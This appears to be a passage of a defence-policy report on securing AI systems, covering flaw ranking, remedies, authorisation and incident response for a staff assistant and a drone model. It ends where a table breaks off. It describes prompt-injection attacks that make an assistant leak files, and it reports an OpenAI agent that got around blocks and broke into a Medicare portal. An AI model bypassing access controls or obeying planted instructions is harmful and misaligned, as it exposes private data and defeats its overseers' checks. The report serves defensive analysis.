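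In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. *B* is only 2.1, but *F* is 6.5 and *T* is 0.97, so the score rises to 7.1. Strong defences would lower it to 4.7. When most of a score comes from the agent's powers, as here, OWASP advises limiting those powers before addressing the underlying flaw.

The score is less good at ranking. It rates seven of OWASP's ten worked examples as critical and the other three as high, while CVSS rates three as critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so the seven critical examples tie for first place. The examples assume weak defences or none, which partly explains the high ratings.

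A bigger weakness is that the formula has no term for a measured attack success rate. It adds points for unpredictable behaviour, but an agent that resists 999 attacks in 1,000 could get the same score as one that resists half. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional until organisations report how well their defences work. Nobody seems to have tested whether two people using AIVSS reach the same score.

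### Three flaws, ranked four ways

Suppose a programme office has three open flaws. The first is an adversarial patch that hides vehicles from the drone, but only in daylight and at short range. The second is a prompt injection that rarely works on the staff assistant, but the assistant can send email. The third is a critical CVE in a server that sorts maintenance records and can be reached only from inside a closed network. The figures below are invented, except the CVSS scores, which are calculated from the values chosen for the formula's inputs.

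| Ranked by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | Server, 9.8 | Injection, 5.3 | Patch, 4.2 |
| Harm if the attack works | Patch, 100 | Injection, 60 | Server, 20 |
| Harm × chance that one attempt works | Patch, 5 | Server, 0.2 | Injection, 0.12 |
| Harm × chance of success within a month | Injection, 38 | Patch, 10 | Server, 0.2 |

The server has the highest score because an intruder could take it over completely. It drops to last when the office considers harm to the mission, because losing it would only delay some repairs. The patch moves to first because the drone could miss a column of vehicles that then ambushes a unit. Leaked convoy schedules are nearly as bad.

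The third ranking adds exposure. The drone flies low enough in daylight on 10% of its passes, and on those passes the patch hides a vehicle half the time, so one attempt has a 5% chance of success. For the server, an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into the closed network, and the attack is then almost certain to work. The injection succeeds on 0.2% of attempts, which puts it just behind the server.

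Accounting for the attacker's costs moves the injection from last to first. At ten cents an email, 500 attempts cost $50 and give a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The enemy can't repeat the other attacks as easily. He may lose the trucks each time a patch fails, so he tries twice a month, for a chance of about 10%. An insider on the closed network probably gets one attempt before someone catches him.

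Attempts with similar emails tend to fail together, so the 63% estimate is too high. But the injection still ranks first unless its monthly chance falls below about 16%. The server's rank is less certain. If defenders found an intruder already on the closed network, the server's monthly risk would rise from 0.2 to nearly 20, moving it up to second.

Under CISA's tree, the office would have 60 days to fix the server if attackers can automate the attack, or until the next upgrade if they can't. If incoming email counts as public access, it would have 14 or 60 days to fix the injection, depending on whether it judges that attack to be automatable. The drone's weakness to the patch would wait until the next upgrade, because the tree covers access over networks and the enemy reaches the drone through its camera. An office that used only the tree would leave its second most serious flaw until last.

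### Less time to patch

AI has made it faster to find flaws in ordinary software, including the software around models. In May 2026, DoD was testing Anthropic's Mythos model for finding such flaws, despite its dispute with the company, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it's giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*. Emil Michael, DoD's technology chief, said the government needed to patch systems before adversaries had the same ability. By August, speakers at a defence intelligence conference were saying that attackers found and exploited flaws faster and that fixes were arriving at an unprecedented rate, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. They added that government networks can't go offline for every update.

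CISA gave similar reasons for its new deadlines. It warned that AI could further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attempted attacks, according to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*. These are officials' judgements, and they don't establish how many days defenders have lost.

CISA (2026) issued the deadlines on 10 June as Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which also lets agencies defer lower-risk flaws. An official said CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because agencies could actually meet it, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). CISA gave agencies 180 days to comply, according to CyberScoop, so they have until 7 December 2026.

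The directive covers federal civilian agencies, so it doesn't bind DoD, but it may still affect DoD's suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory from the same date, and the companies behind DoD's chatbots also sell to civilian agencies.

DoD's own instruction sets no fixed number of days for patching a flaw. Each DoD organisation writes its own patching schedule, and US Cyber Command can order specific fixes or disconnect a system from the network. This flexibility suits a drone in the field better than a three-day rule would. But an office with no order from Cyber Command could leave a serious flaw open for months without missing any deadline in the instruction. The office should therefore set its own deadlines, and could start from CISA's for ordinary CVEs.

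AI also affects the answers used to rank flaws. An attack that took an expert a week to adapt to each target may soon run automatically, which would move the deadline for fixing the server flaw from "next upgrade" to 60 days. OWASP gives a flaw with a working attack method almost the same weight as one already under attack, partly because AI agents can turn a description into a usable attack.

Rankings go out of date quickly. Hellsten and colleagues cite research that found an average of 677 flaws changed EPSS score each day over a 360-day period. An office should redo its ranking whenever CISA lists one of its flaws, someone publishes a better attack, or a system gets a new tool or mission.

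## Fixing a flaw and approving the changed system

Once a programme office has decided which flaw to tackle first, it usually has several remedies to choose from. Quick remedies limit the harm but leave the flaw in place. Slower ones change the model or the software around it, and then somebody has to test the changed system and approve it again.

### Remedies from quickest to slowest

The times in this table are rough estimates. The last column assumes that a commercial supplier holds the model.

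| Remedy | Time | Main side effect | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Minutes to hours | Staff do part of the work by hand | The programme office |
| Restrict use | Hours to days | Fewer missions or slower ones | The commander or the office |
| Add a filter | Days to weeks | Some harmless inputs get blocked | The office, or the supplier inside its own service |
| Patch the software | Days to months | Other functions may break | Whoever maintains the faulty program |
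| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | More errors on ordinary inputs | Usually only the supplier |
| Replace the model | Months | Staff must rebuild prompts and agents, and testers must start again | The office, if it has another supplier |
| Withdraw the system | Hours to order, perhaps years to fill the gap | The unit loses the capability | The commander or the office |

The staff assistant's office can switch off the mail tool within an hour of hearing about a prompt injection. The drone's office can stop the command system from acting on labels that no operator has confirmed. Either step takes up people's time every day until someone reverses it.

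A restriction on use works only if people follow it. If an adversarial patch hides vehicles only in daylight, a commander could order crews to check important roads with a thermal camera as well. A tired crew may skip the thermal check, and the office might not find out.

Software patches can introduce new flaws, especially now that AI writes many of them. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that DoD treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. The check takes time, but a bad patch to the program that enforces the assistant's permissions could expose every file the assistant can reach.

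With a closed model, DoD can apply the quickest and most drastic remedies itself, but it depends on the supplier for retraining. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, after researchers reported it. A customer who knew about the flaw during those months could have restricted Copilot or stopped using it, but could not have repaired Microsoft's servers.

An office will often use several remedies in turn. It might remove the mail tool on Monday, add a filter the following week and receive a retrained model in the spring. It should decide at the start how low the attack success rate must be before it restores the mail tool. Otherwise, staff who miss the tool will press for its return, and the office will have no agreed standard for deciding.

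### Can anyone patch an AI flaw?

Sinha and colleagues argue that many of the best-known flaws in AI have no known fix, which is a fair description of models. Researchers have studied adversarial inputs to image classifiers for more than a decade but, according to Sinha and colleagues, have made little progress in resisting them.

The claim is weaker for whole systems. They compare the problem to the Border Gateway Protocol, which internet networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, and other networks may then send it the traffic. The protocol is too entrenched to replace, but people still bank online because encryption stops anyone who diverts the traffic from reading it.

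However, designs that work around an unreliable model are better at preventing a harmful action than at producing a correct answer, just as encryption can protect traffic but can't guarantee that it arrives. Separating privileges can stop the staff assistant from leaking convoy schedules even if it follows a planted instruction, but can't make its summaries accurate. The drone gains less from such designs because its whole function is to give correct answers. Requiring an operator to confirm every target may prevent a wrongful strike, but it won't reveal a truck that the model missed.

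Sinha and colleagues see one advantage over the internet's old protocols, because organisations have not yet locked themselves into insecure AI designs. That advantage may not last long. Anthropic announced its $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and by the following March DoD staff had built so much around Claude that removing it took months.

### A retraining example

Suppose developers retrain the drone's model on pictures of vehicles with adversarial patches, with these invented results:

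| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on clean images | 8% | 14% |
| Misses on attacked images | 80% | 45% |

Let *a* be the share of vehicle images in which the enemy has used a patch. The old model's overall miss rate is

0.08(1 − *a*) + 0.80*a* = 0.08 + 0.72*a*,

and the retrained model's is

0.14(1 − *a*) + 0.45*a* = 0.14 + 0.31*a*.

The retrained model misses fewer vehicles only if 0.41*a* is greater than 0.06, that is, if the enemy attacks more than about 15% of images.

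If the enemy attacks 5% of images, the old model misses 116 vehicles in every 1,000 images and the retrained one about 156, so on average the office should keep the old model. However, the enemy chooses which 50 images to attack. He can leave his supply trucks without patches for weeks and save the patches for an armoured column heading for a bridge. The old model would miss 40 of those 50 vehicles, and the retrained one 22 or 23.

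One way to account for this is to give the misses different weights. Suppose that missing an attacked vehicle does *k* times as much harm as missing another one. Retraining is then worthwhile if

0.35*ak* > 0.06(1 − *a*).

When *a* is 5%, *k* has to be more than about 3.3. That seems easy to meet if the enemy uses patches only for his most important moves.

Repeated passes also favour the retrained model. If a drone passes the same patched truck three times and the results are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is 51% with the old model and 9% with the retrained one. For a truck without a patch, the chances are 0.05% and 0.3%, so the retrained model's extra misses on clean images hardly matter. The real improvement would be smaller, since a patch that works on one pass will probably work on the next.

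The enemy may also switch to netting if patches stop working well, leaving DoD with more misses on clean images and little benefit in return. The office should therefore compare the models' miss rates against the enemy's best available method. That rate is 80% for the old model and, for the retrained one, 45% or whatever netting achieves, if that is higher.

Crews could carry both models and load the retrained one when intelligence reports mention patches. The office would then have two models to test, update and get approved.

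### Approving the change

To get an authorisation to operate, the team gives the authorising official a file of test results, known flaws and planned mitigations. If the official accepts the remaining risk, the authorisation traditionally lasts up to three years. A major change can require a new decision, which is awkward when a supplier replaces its commercial model every few months.

Under continuous authorisation, the official approves the team's way of building, testing and monitoring software. Each update that passes the agreed checks can then go into use without a separate signature. The official must keep reviewing the evidence and can withdraw the approval if the team's standards fall.

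DoD's Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, introduced in 2025, extends this idea to the whole department. In announcing it, the Department of War criticised the previous framework for relying on static checklists and manual work. The new one has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system is deployed, and dashboards alert defenders to threats. Its ten principles include automation, sharing assessments between systems, and monitoring that keeps a system in a "constant ATO posture", meaning its authorisation stays current. The announcement contains nothing specific about AI models.

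DoD's September 2026 software instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), requires software teams to produce machine-readable security evidence, such as lists of components and scan results. Authorising officials must accept this standard evidence from other parts of DoD instead of repeating the assessments. Teams must also track each test finding until they have dealt with it. Even with automation, the instruction requires periodic, independent government cyber tests. It exempts software that DoD develops with research and prototype money, until that software moves into acquisition or operational use.

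Harper reports that DoD organisations must set risk requirements for each use of AI, check that the system meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and keep monitoring its performance against them afterwards. This approach suits AI models better than a general approval would.

Automated checks on code will miss most changes in a model's behaviour. If a supplier replaces the weights, a scanner that checks program versions against known vulnerabilities (CVEs) may find nothing new. An office with continuous authorisation should therefore rerun its saved attacks and a set of ordinary tasks whenever the model changes, and block the update if the attack success rate goes above an agreed limit.

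Such a test needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. A program can send the staff assistant thousands of test emails overnight, but nobody can fly 2,300 missions after every update to the drone. Continuous authorisation therefore suits the assistant much better than the drone, which still needs a person to judge a small number of field tests.

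### The 30-day goal

In a strategy memo issued on 9 January, Hegseth made it a "primary procurement criterion" that new models can be fielded within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He said DoD must remove "blockers" in areas including testing and authorisations to operate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in law. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

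Approving new models quickly can improve security. Newer models are often harder to attack, and a supplier may fix a weakness only in its next release. If authorisation takes six months, staff spend those months using an older model with flaws that the supplier has already reduced in the new one.

The 30-day goal leaves less time for retesting. Suppose that moving a model to a classified network and completing the paperwork take ten days. The remaining 20 are plenty for automated attacks, but human testers may need most of that time to learn how the new model behaves. Outsiders also start attacking a commercial model on the day it comes out. An office that waited three months could learn from the flaws they found, while one that meets the goal may discover the same flaws after its staff have started using the model.

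An office can get much of the benefit of both approaches by approving the model and its permissions separately. It could field the new model within 30 days, but only to summarise a limited set of documents, and without giving it any way to send anything out. The old model would keep access to the mail tool until the red team had finished testing the new one. This works only if the supplier keeps the old version running.

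The waiver board could remove some of these safeguards. It can't waive section 1512, in which Congress required an AI security policy that covers testing. But DoD writes the detailed rules under that section, and Hegseth's memo leaves it unclear whether the board could waive those rules. An office that receives a waiver should record which tests it skipped and run them after fielding.

### Updating equipment that is usually offline

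An administrator can replace the assistant's model for everyone at once, but to update the drones, someone has to bring each one in and connect it to a maintenance laptop. The September instruction calls for shared software tools that also work in "disconnected/tactical environments". The programme office still has to plan how an update will reach every drone.

For a new image model, the developers first compress the retrained weights to fit the drone's computer. They then test and sign the compressed file, and a crew installs it. Before the next flight, the drone should label a few stored pictures so the crew can compare its labels with the expected ones.

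The fleet will run a mix of versions for months. If a tenth of the drones still using the old model come in for the update each week, about half the fleet will have the new model after seven weeks, and 5% will still have the old one after 28. Commanders need to know which drones have been updated so they can send those where the enemy is using patches.

The old model's signature remains valid after the update, so someone with access to a maintenance laptop could reinstall the flawed version and the drone would accept it. The drone can reject any model older than its current one, but then the crew can't return to the old model if the new one fails. The office could allow emergency rollbacks only with a second key held by an authorised officer.

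The formal approval process may not apply to the change. Under interim Army rules of February 2026, drones of up to 55 pounds need an authorisation to operate and an authority to connect before they join DoD's network, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Interim Cybersecurity Guidance for Small UAS*. Drones on an approved list receive the authorisation to operate by type but still need the authority to connect. Drones that never connect to Army networks are exempt from formal authorisation if they meet other requirements. The rules also exclude small drones for intelligence gathering, which may include the reconnaissance drone.

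The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the network, since a drone that never connects can't infect it, but an enemy can still attack the drone's model through its camera. The programme office should therefore require its own approval for new weights, with field results attached, even when Army rules require none.

### The Army's command-and-control prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a major new Army system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Army had given the drone maker Anduril $100 million to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. In September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the system, wrote in a memo that the Army had to treat the prototype as "very high risk", according to Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

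Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that no log recorded what they did. The platform also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

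Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. That statement doesn't contradict Chiulli's findings about other companies' applications.

Collins (2025) reported on 2 October that the Army had resolved the risks. But the next day, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Reuters that he thought one application still had vulnerabilities, and that many other issues had taken only days or weeks to fix. He expected that the Palantir cloud service underlying NGC2 could receive continuous authorisation the following week.

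Repairs that fast are plausible, because missing access controls and logs are ordinary software faults, but there is less independent public evidence of them. GAO reported in August 2026 that Army evaluators had seen progress across the system at a test early that year. The evaluators left a vulnerability review and tests with degraded communications to later events.

By August, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials said that each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, and that scanning continued afterwards, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Some soldiers also lost access to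 parts of NGC2 because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. Those maps would also be useful if the Army had to withdraw an application in the field.

In September 2026, III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with the NGC2 prototype under a new fielding process, according to *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

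Chiulli's memo is a good example of what authorisation is for, since it gave the Army a frank list of faults while few units depended on the system. Code scans and access checks can find most of those faults, but they won't reveal whether planted text can hijack one of NGC2's AI functions, so the Army has to test for that separately.

### What it took to replace Claude

DoD's removal of Anthropic's products in 2026 began with a dispute over contract terms, but it is rare evidence of how long it takes to replace a model. On 27 February, Hegseth gave DoD six months to stop using them. In an order dated 6 March, DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military organisations and contractors 180 days. She also warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only she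 could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work that had a plan to reduce the risk and no workable alternative.

Joe Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, estimated that certifying a replacement for Claude could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, which used prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude Code. DoD's developers stood to lose agents they had made to sift large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, while others delayed, hoping the two sides would settle.

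On 10 September, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). DoD announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including for operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's unless some Maven users kept an older setup.

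The replacement therefore took a little over seven months, longer than DoD had ordered but shorter than Saunders had feared. It had the Secretary's personal backing and three large companies ready to supply alternatives, and most programme offices would have neither. If DoD had been replacing Claude because of a dangerous backdoor, it would have had to either switch Claude off and do the work by hand for those seven months, or keep using a model it knew to be compromised.

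Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. In March, an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. None of these comments shows how well the new models resist attack.

An office can prepare to switch models by keeping a second one tested and approved, and by storing its prompts and workflows outside any one supplier's tools. Hegseth's January memo supports this by requiring designs that let DoD replace components quickly. But a second model raises testing costs and may share the flaw that made the office want to switch.

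The court case over Anthropic also raised the question of who controls a model after DoD approves it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The appeals court still upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, partly because it had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

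The court's point about updates would apply to almost any company that supplies DoD with a model. Testing each new version before it goes live limits the risk but delays the supplier's urgent fixes, so the office needs a shorter set of tests for emergencies.

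## Detecting and handling an attack on a fielded system

Some failures will happen in the field, however carefully a programme office tests a system and approves its updates. Someone then has to notice them and decide how to respond, often before anyone knows whether an enemy caused them.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the underlying information, found that the report was wrong and called off the operation. CNN broke the story in September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The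 Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The mistake began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and that the analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said the chatbot probably shouldn't have been used this way.

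None of these accounts suggests that anyone attacked the chatbot. But an adversary who wanted a clash between the United States and China could have produced the same false report by planting a document where the chatbot would find it. The people preparing to board the ship could not have told from the report alone whether it resulted from an error or an attack. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that the public does not know what checks the report went through before it reached them. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a government or commercial tool. If the analyst used an outside service, DoD may not have a full record of what happened.

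Errors can also have several causes. Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on Maven all contributed to the February strike on the Iranian school, according to a Bloomberg story that The Western Journal cites. UN investigators say the strike killed 157 people, about 123 of them children.

### What to log

To tell an attack from an error, investigators need five kinds of record.

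| Record | Staff assistant | Drone | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, the standing instructions and all other text the model received | Video and readings from other sensors | Planted text, or a pattern meant to fool the model |
| Model version | Which model answered, with which settings and filters | The hash of the model file | Tampering, or an update that changed the model's behaviour |
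| Retrieved documents | A copy of each document as it was at the time | Maps and target lists loaded before take-off | A false or outdated source |
| Tool calls | Each request, its recipient and the result | Commands to the autopilot and messages to the command system | An action that nobody asked for |
| Operator actions | What the user edited, approved and sent | Which labels the operator confirmed or overruled | A human mistake |

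Investigators can use these records to rerun the event. They have to do this many times because a language model's answers vary. Suppose the chatbot repeats a false claim in 40 of 100 runs with the original documents, but in none of 100 runs after investigators remove one web page. That page almost certainly caused the error. To find out whether somebody planted the page or its author made an honest mistake, investigators would have to look at who published it and whether similar text has appeared elsewhere.

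For the drone, they can blank out part of a frame, such as a panel on a truck's roof, and check whether the model then labels the truck. If it does, the panel was keeping the model from detecting the truck. The panel could still be an ordinary tarpaulin rather than an attack, since plain coverings also fool some models.

### What bandwidth and secrecy prevent

A drone can't send all of this data home. Video at 4 megabits a second adds up to 1.8 gigabytes an hour, and a jammed link carries nothing. A log of the model's labels is much smaller, at about 0.1 gigabytes an hour for ten 100-byte labels per frame and 30 frames a second. The drone can therefore store every label on board, along with full video of any unusual event and of some randomly chosen periods. The random periods are needed because a truck that the model never labels doesn't register as an unusual event.

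If the drone crashes in enemy territory, the office loses the log and the enemy may recover it. The drone can encrypt its records with a public key while the matching secret key stays at base, so whoever captures the drone can't read what it has already recorded.

The assistant's logs are easy to collect but hard to share. A log of the ship analyst's session would have contained secret signals intelligence, so the engineers who best understood the model might not have been cleared to read it. The office can ask the supplier to clear a few engineers in advance. It can also try to reproduce the failure with invented documents, but this is slower and may not work, because the failure may depend on the exact wording.

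Logs contain whatever text the attacker planted. If analysts use a language model to summarise them, that text could hijack the summarising model as well. That model should therefore have no tools for sending or deleting anything.

### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring software can check a model's inputs or the system's behaviour. Input checks can flag hidden text in an email or a video frame unlike anything in the training pictures. Behaviour checks can flag an assistant that opens files unrelated to the user's request, or a drone that repeatedly stops labelling a vehicle. Behaviour is often the better clue to theft, because an attacker can keep rewording an email but still has to get the stolen file out. Behaviour checks are less useful when the attacker only wants the assistant to write a misleading summary, because writing summaries is part of its normal work.

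As with scans for backdoors, even an excellent detector will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. If *p* is now the share of inputs that are hostile, and *d* and *f* are the shares of hostile and harmless inputs that the detector flags, the share of alarms that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 10,000 is hostile. In a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 hostile ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

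If GenAI.mil's roughly 500,000 daily users each gave it ten inputs a day, this detector would raise about 50,000 alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take more than 500 full-time staff. DoD is already about 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). DoD is making AI a compulsory part of these staff's training, which should at least help them recognise prompt injections.

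Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share of alarms that are real to about half, while catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would hardly change it. The drone needs an even lower false alarm rate if its detector checks every frame. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate means 1,080 false alarms an hour, and the operator would soon switch the detector off.

### A second signal

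A second signal can make an alarm much more reliable. In the example, the odds that an input is hostile start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*, which is 99, to give 1 to 101. If a second, independent detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, the odds become roughly even. A third brings them to about 97 to 1. But an office that waited for all three alarms would catch only 97% of attacks.

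The detectors also have to make different mistakes. Two text filters trained on similar examples will often flag the same harmless emails. If the second filter flags 30% of the harmless emails that the first one flagged, only about 3% of the emails flagged by both are attacks.

A different kind of signal is therefore more useful than a second filter. The office can put a few decoy files, such as a convoy schedule for a unit that doesn't exist, among the assistant's documents. A legitimate search might open one by accident, but nobody has a good reason to send one outside the organisation. For the drone, if a thermal camera picks up a hot engine where the image model has labelled nothing, that is a good reason to look again. The heat could also come from a generator, so someone still has to check the video.

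Intelligence reports need the same care. If a second chatbot had read the false report about the ship and agreed with it, its agreement would have added no evidence, because both answers would have had the same source. People found the error by going back to the original information, but they did so only shortly before the planned boarding.

How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how common attacks are. If the enemy starts a campaign and one input in 100 becomes hostile, a single alarm from the same detector is correct half the time. Analysts should take alarms more seriously when other units report attacks.

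### The response in order

The office should limit the harm before it knows the cause. The steps are similar for both systems.

| Step | Staff assistant | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the harm | Block outgoing messages and cut access to sensitive files | Stop automatic action on labels and have the operator watch the plain video |
| Preserve evidence | Save the session, the logs and the suspect email | Copy the stored video and the model file before anyone resets the drone |
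| Notify | Tell network defenders, the supplier and the owners of any leaked data | Tell the commander, other crews in the area and the contractor |
| Find related systems | Search for agents with the same model and mailboxes with the same email | Search for drones with the same model hash |
| Roll back | Remove the planted text, and restore an older model if an update was at fault | Reinstall the last trusted model if an update or tampering was at fault |
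| Retest | Replay the attack with many variations | Fly over a copy of the suspicious panel |
| Return to service | Restore reading first and sending last | Restore labels first and automatic action last |

The first two steps can conflict. Closing the assistant's session may erase the text the model was working from, and cutting the power wipes a computer's memory. It is usually better to block the dangerous tools and leave the session open until someone has copied it.

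Rolling back to an older model helps if a recent update or tampering caused the problem. It rarely helps against prompt injection or an adversarial patch, because the older model probably has the same weakness. In those cases the office has to keep its restrictions in place until it has a lasting fix.

If an agent saves notes between sessions, the office should check those notes for the planted instruction as well as delete the malicious email. Otherwise, the agent may read the instruction again in its next session. The office should also replace any password that the agent could have read.

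Some investigations will end without an answer, especially if the drone never came back. The office then has to decide whether to return the other drones to service with extra restrictions and more detailed logging, or keep them grounded because of a threat that may not exist.

### Who decides during a mission

Suppose a drone is watching a road for a convoy when its operator suspects that the model is failing to detect trucks. The programme office knows most about the flaw, but the commander knows what could happen if nobody watches the road. Network defenders may want to disconnect the system to protect other units. They can't settle in the middle of the mission whether to keep using the system, so the programme office should get them to agree on the rules beforehand.

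The drone's operator should be able to switch to plain video without asking anyone. The commander should decide whether the mission continues. Defenders could have authority to block the AI staff assistant's outgoing messages immediately, but should consult the commander before shutting down anything that a current mission depends on, unless the attack is spreading. After the mission, the programme office should decide when the system returns to normal use, because the commander may be too eager to have it back. If the radio link is jammed, nobody can send these decisions to the drone, so it needs a preset rule. It might keep recording, take no action based on the labels its AI produces, and fly home.

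An enemy can exploit a cautious response. If one crude malicious email is enough to make a headquarters shut down its AI assistant, the enemy can send one before every offensive. It can also put strange panels on worthless trucks in the hope that DoD will ground its drones.

A simple rule helps here. Let *q* be the chance that a harmful attack is under way, *H* the harm it would do and *S* the cost of the response. If the response would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

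*qH* > *S*.

Suppose a leak would do 60 units of harm, shutting down the assistant for the whole headquarters would do 20, and holding one user's outgoing mail for a check would do 0.5. A shutdown is then worthwhile only if *q*, the chance that the alarm is real, is above 33%, but holding the mail is worthwhile if *q* is above about 0.8%. The single alarm in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of being real, justifies holding the mail. Two independent alarms would justify the shutdown. The units are invented, but the example shows why an office needs an off switch and also small, quick responses, which leave the enemy very little to gain from a fake attack.

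Staff who regularly practise working without the assistant also lower *S*, which makes a shutdown less costly whether the attack is real or fake.

The enemy may also benefit if staff stop trusting their tools. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, has warned that people with simple AI tools are already undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, Defense One reports. An office can limit the loss of trust by telling users what happened and which functions are still safe, since rumours of a hacked assistant could keep people away from it for months.

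### Reporting duties now in force

DoD's main manual on handling cyber incidents is CJCSM 6510.01B, *Cyber Incident Handling Program*, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2012. A chart of DoD cybersecurity policies from CSIAC, a DoD information centre, still listed it in November 2025, along with a newer instruction on cyber incident response. The manual covers the process from detection to the review afterwards. It sorts events into categories such as intrusions, denial of service and malicious software, and sets reporting deadlines that depend on the category and the harm, with the shortest measured in minutes.

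The manual has no category designed for cases where someone fools a model with a painted panel, but it has one for suspicious events still under investigation and another for anomalies that turn out to be harmless. An office can file a missing label under the first category and move it later.

Procurement rules require many contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery and to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The rules apply mainly to incidents that affect protected defence information or the systems that hold it. They define a cyber incident as an action taken through computer networks, so an email that makes a contractor's AI assistant leak a protected file would probably count, but a pattern painted on a truck to fool an image-recognition system would not.

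CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains how companies and agencies can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with checklists of what to include. It suits AI better than the older rules do, but it is voluntary. A programme office could make the checklists compulsory for its suppliers by putting them in the contract.

### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows the harm late notice can cause. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface without a password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to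 parliament.

Nobody had told the OpenAI agent to attack anything. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, Jose and Thomas (2026) report that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the agent met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them. Whether this was an attack or an error made little practical difference to the server's owner, because the agent was reading non-public files either way.

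The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
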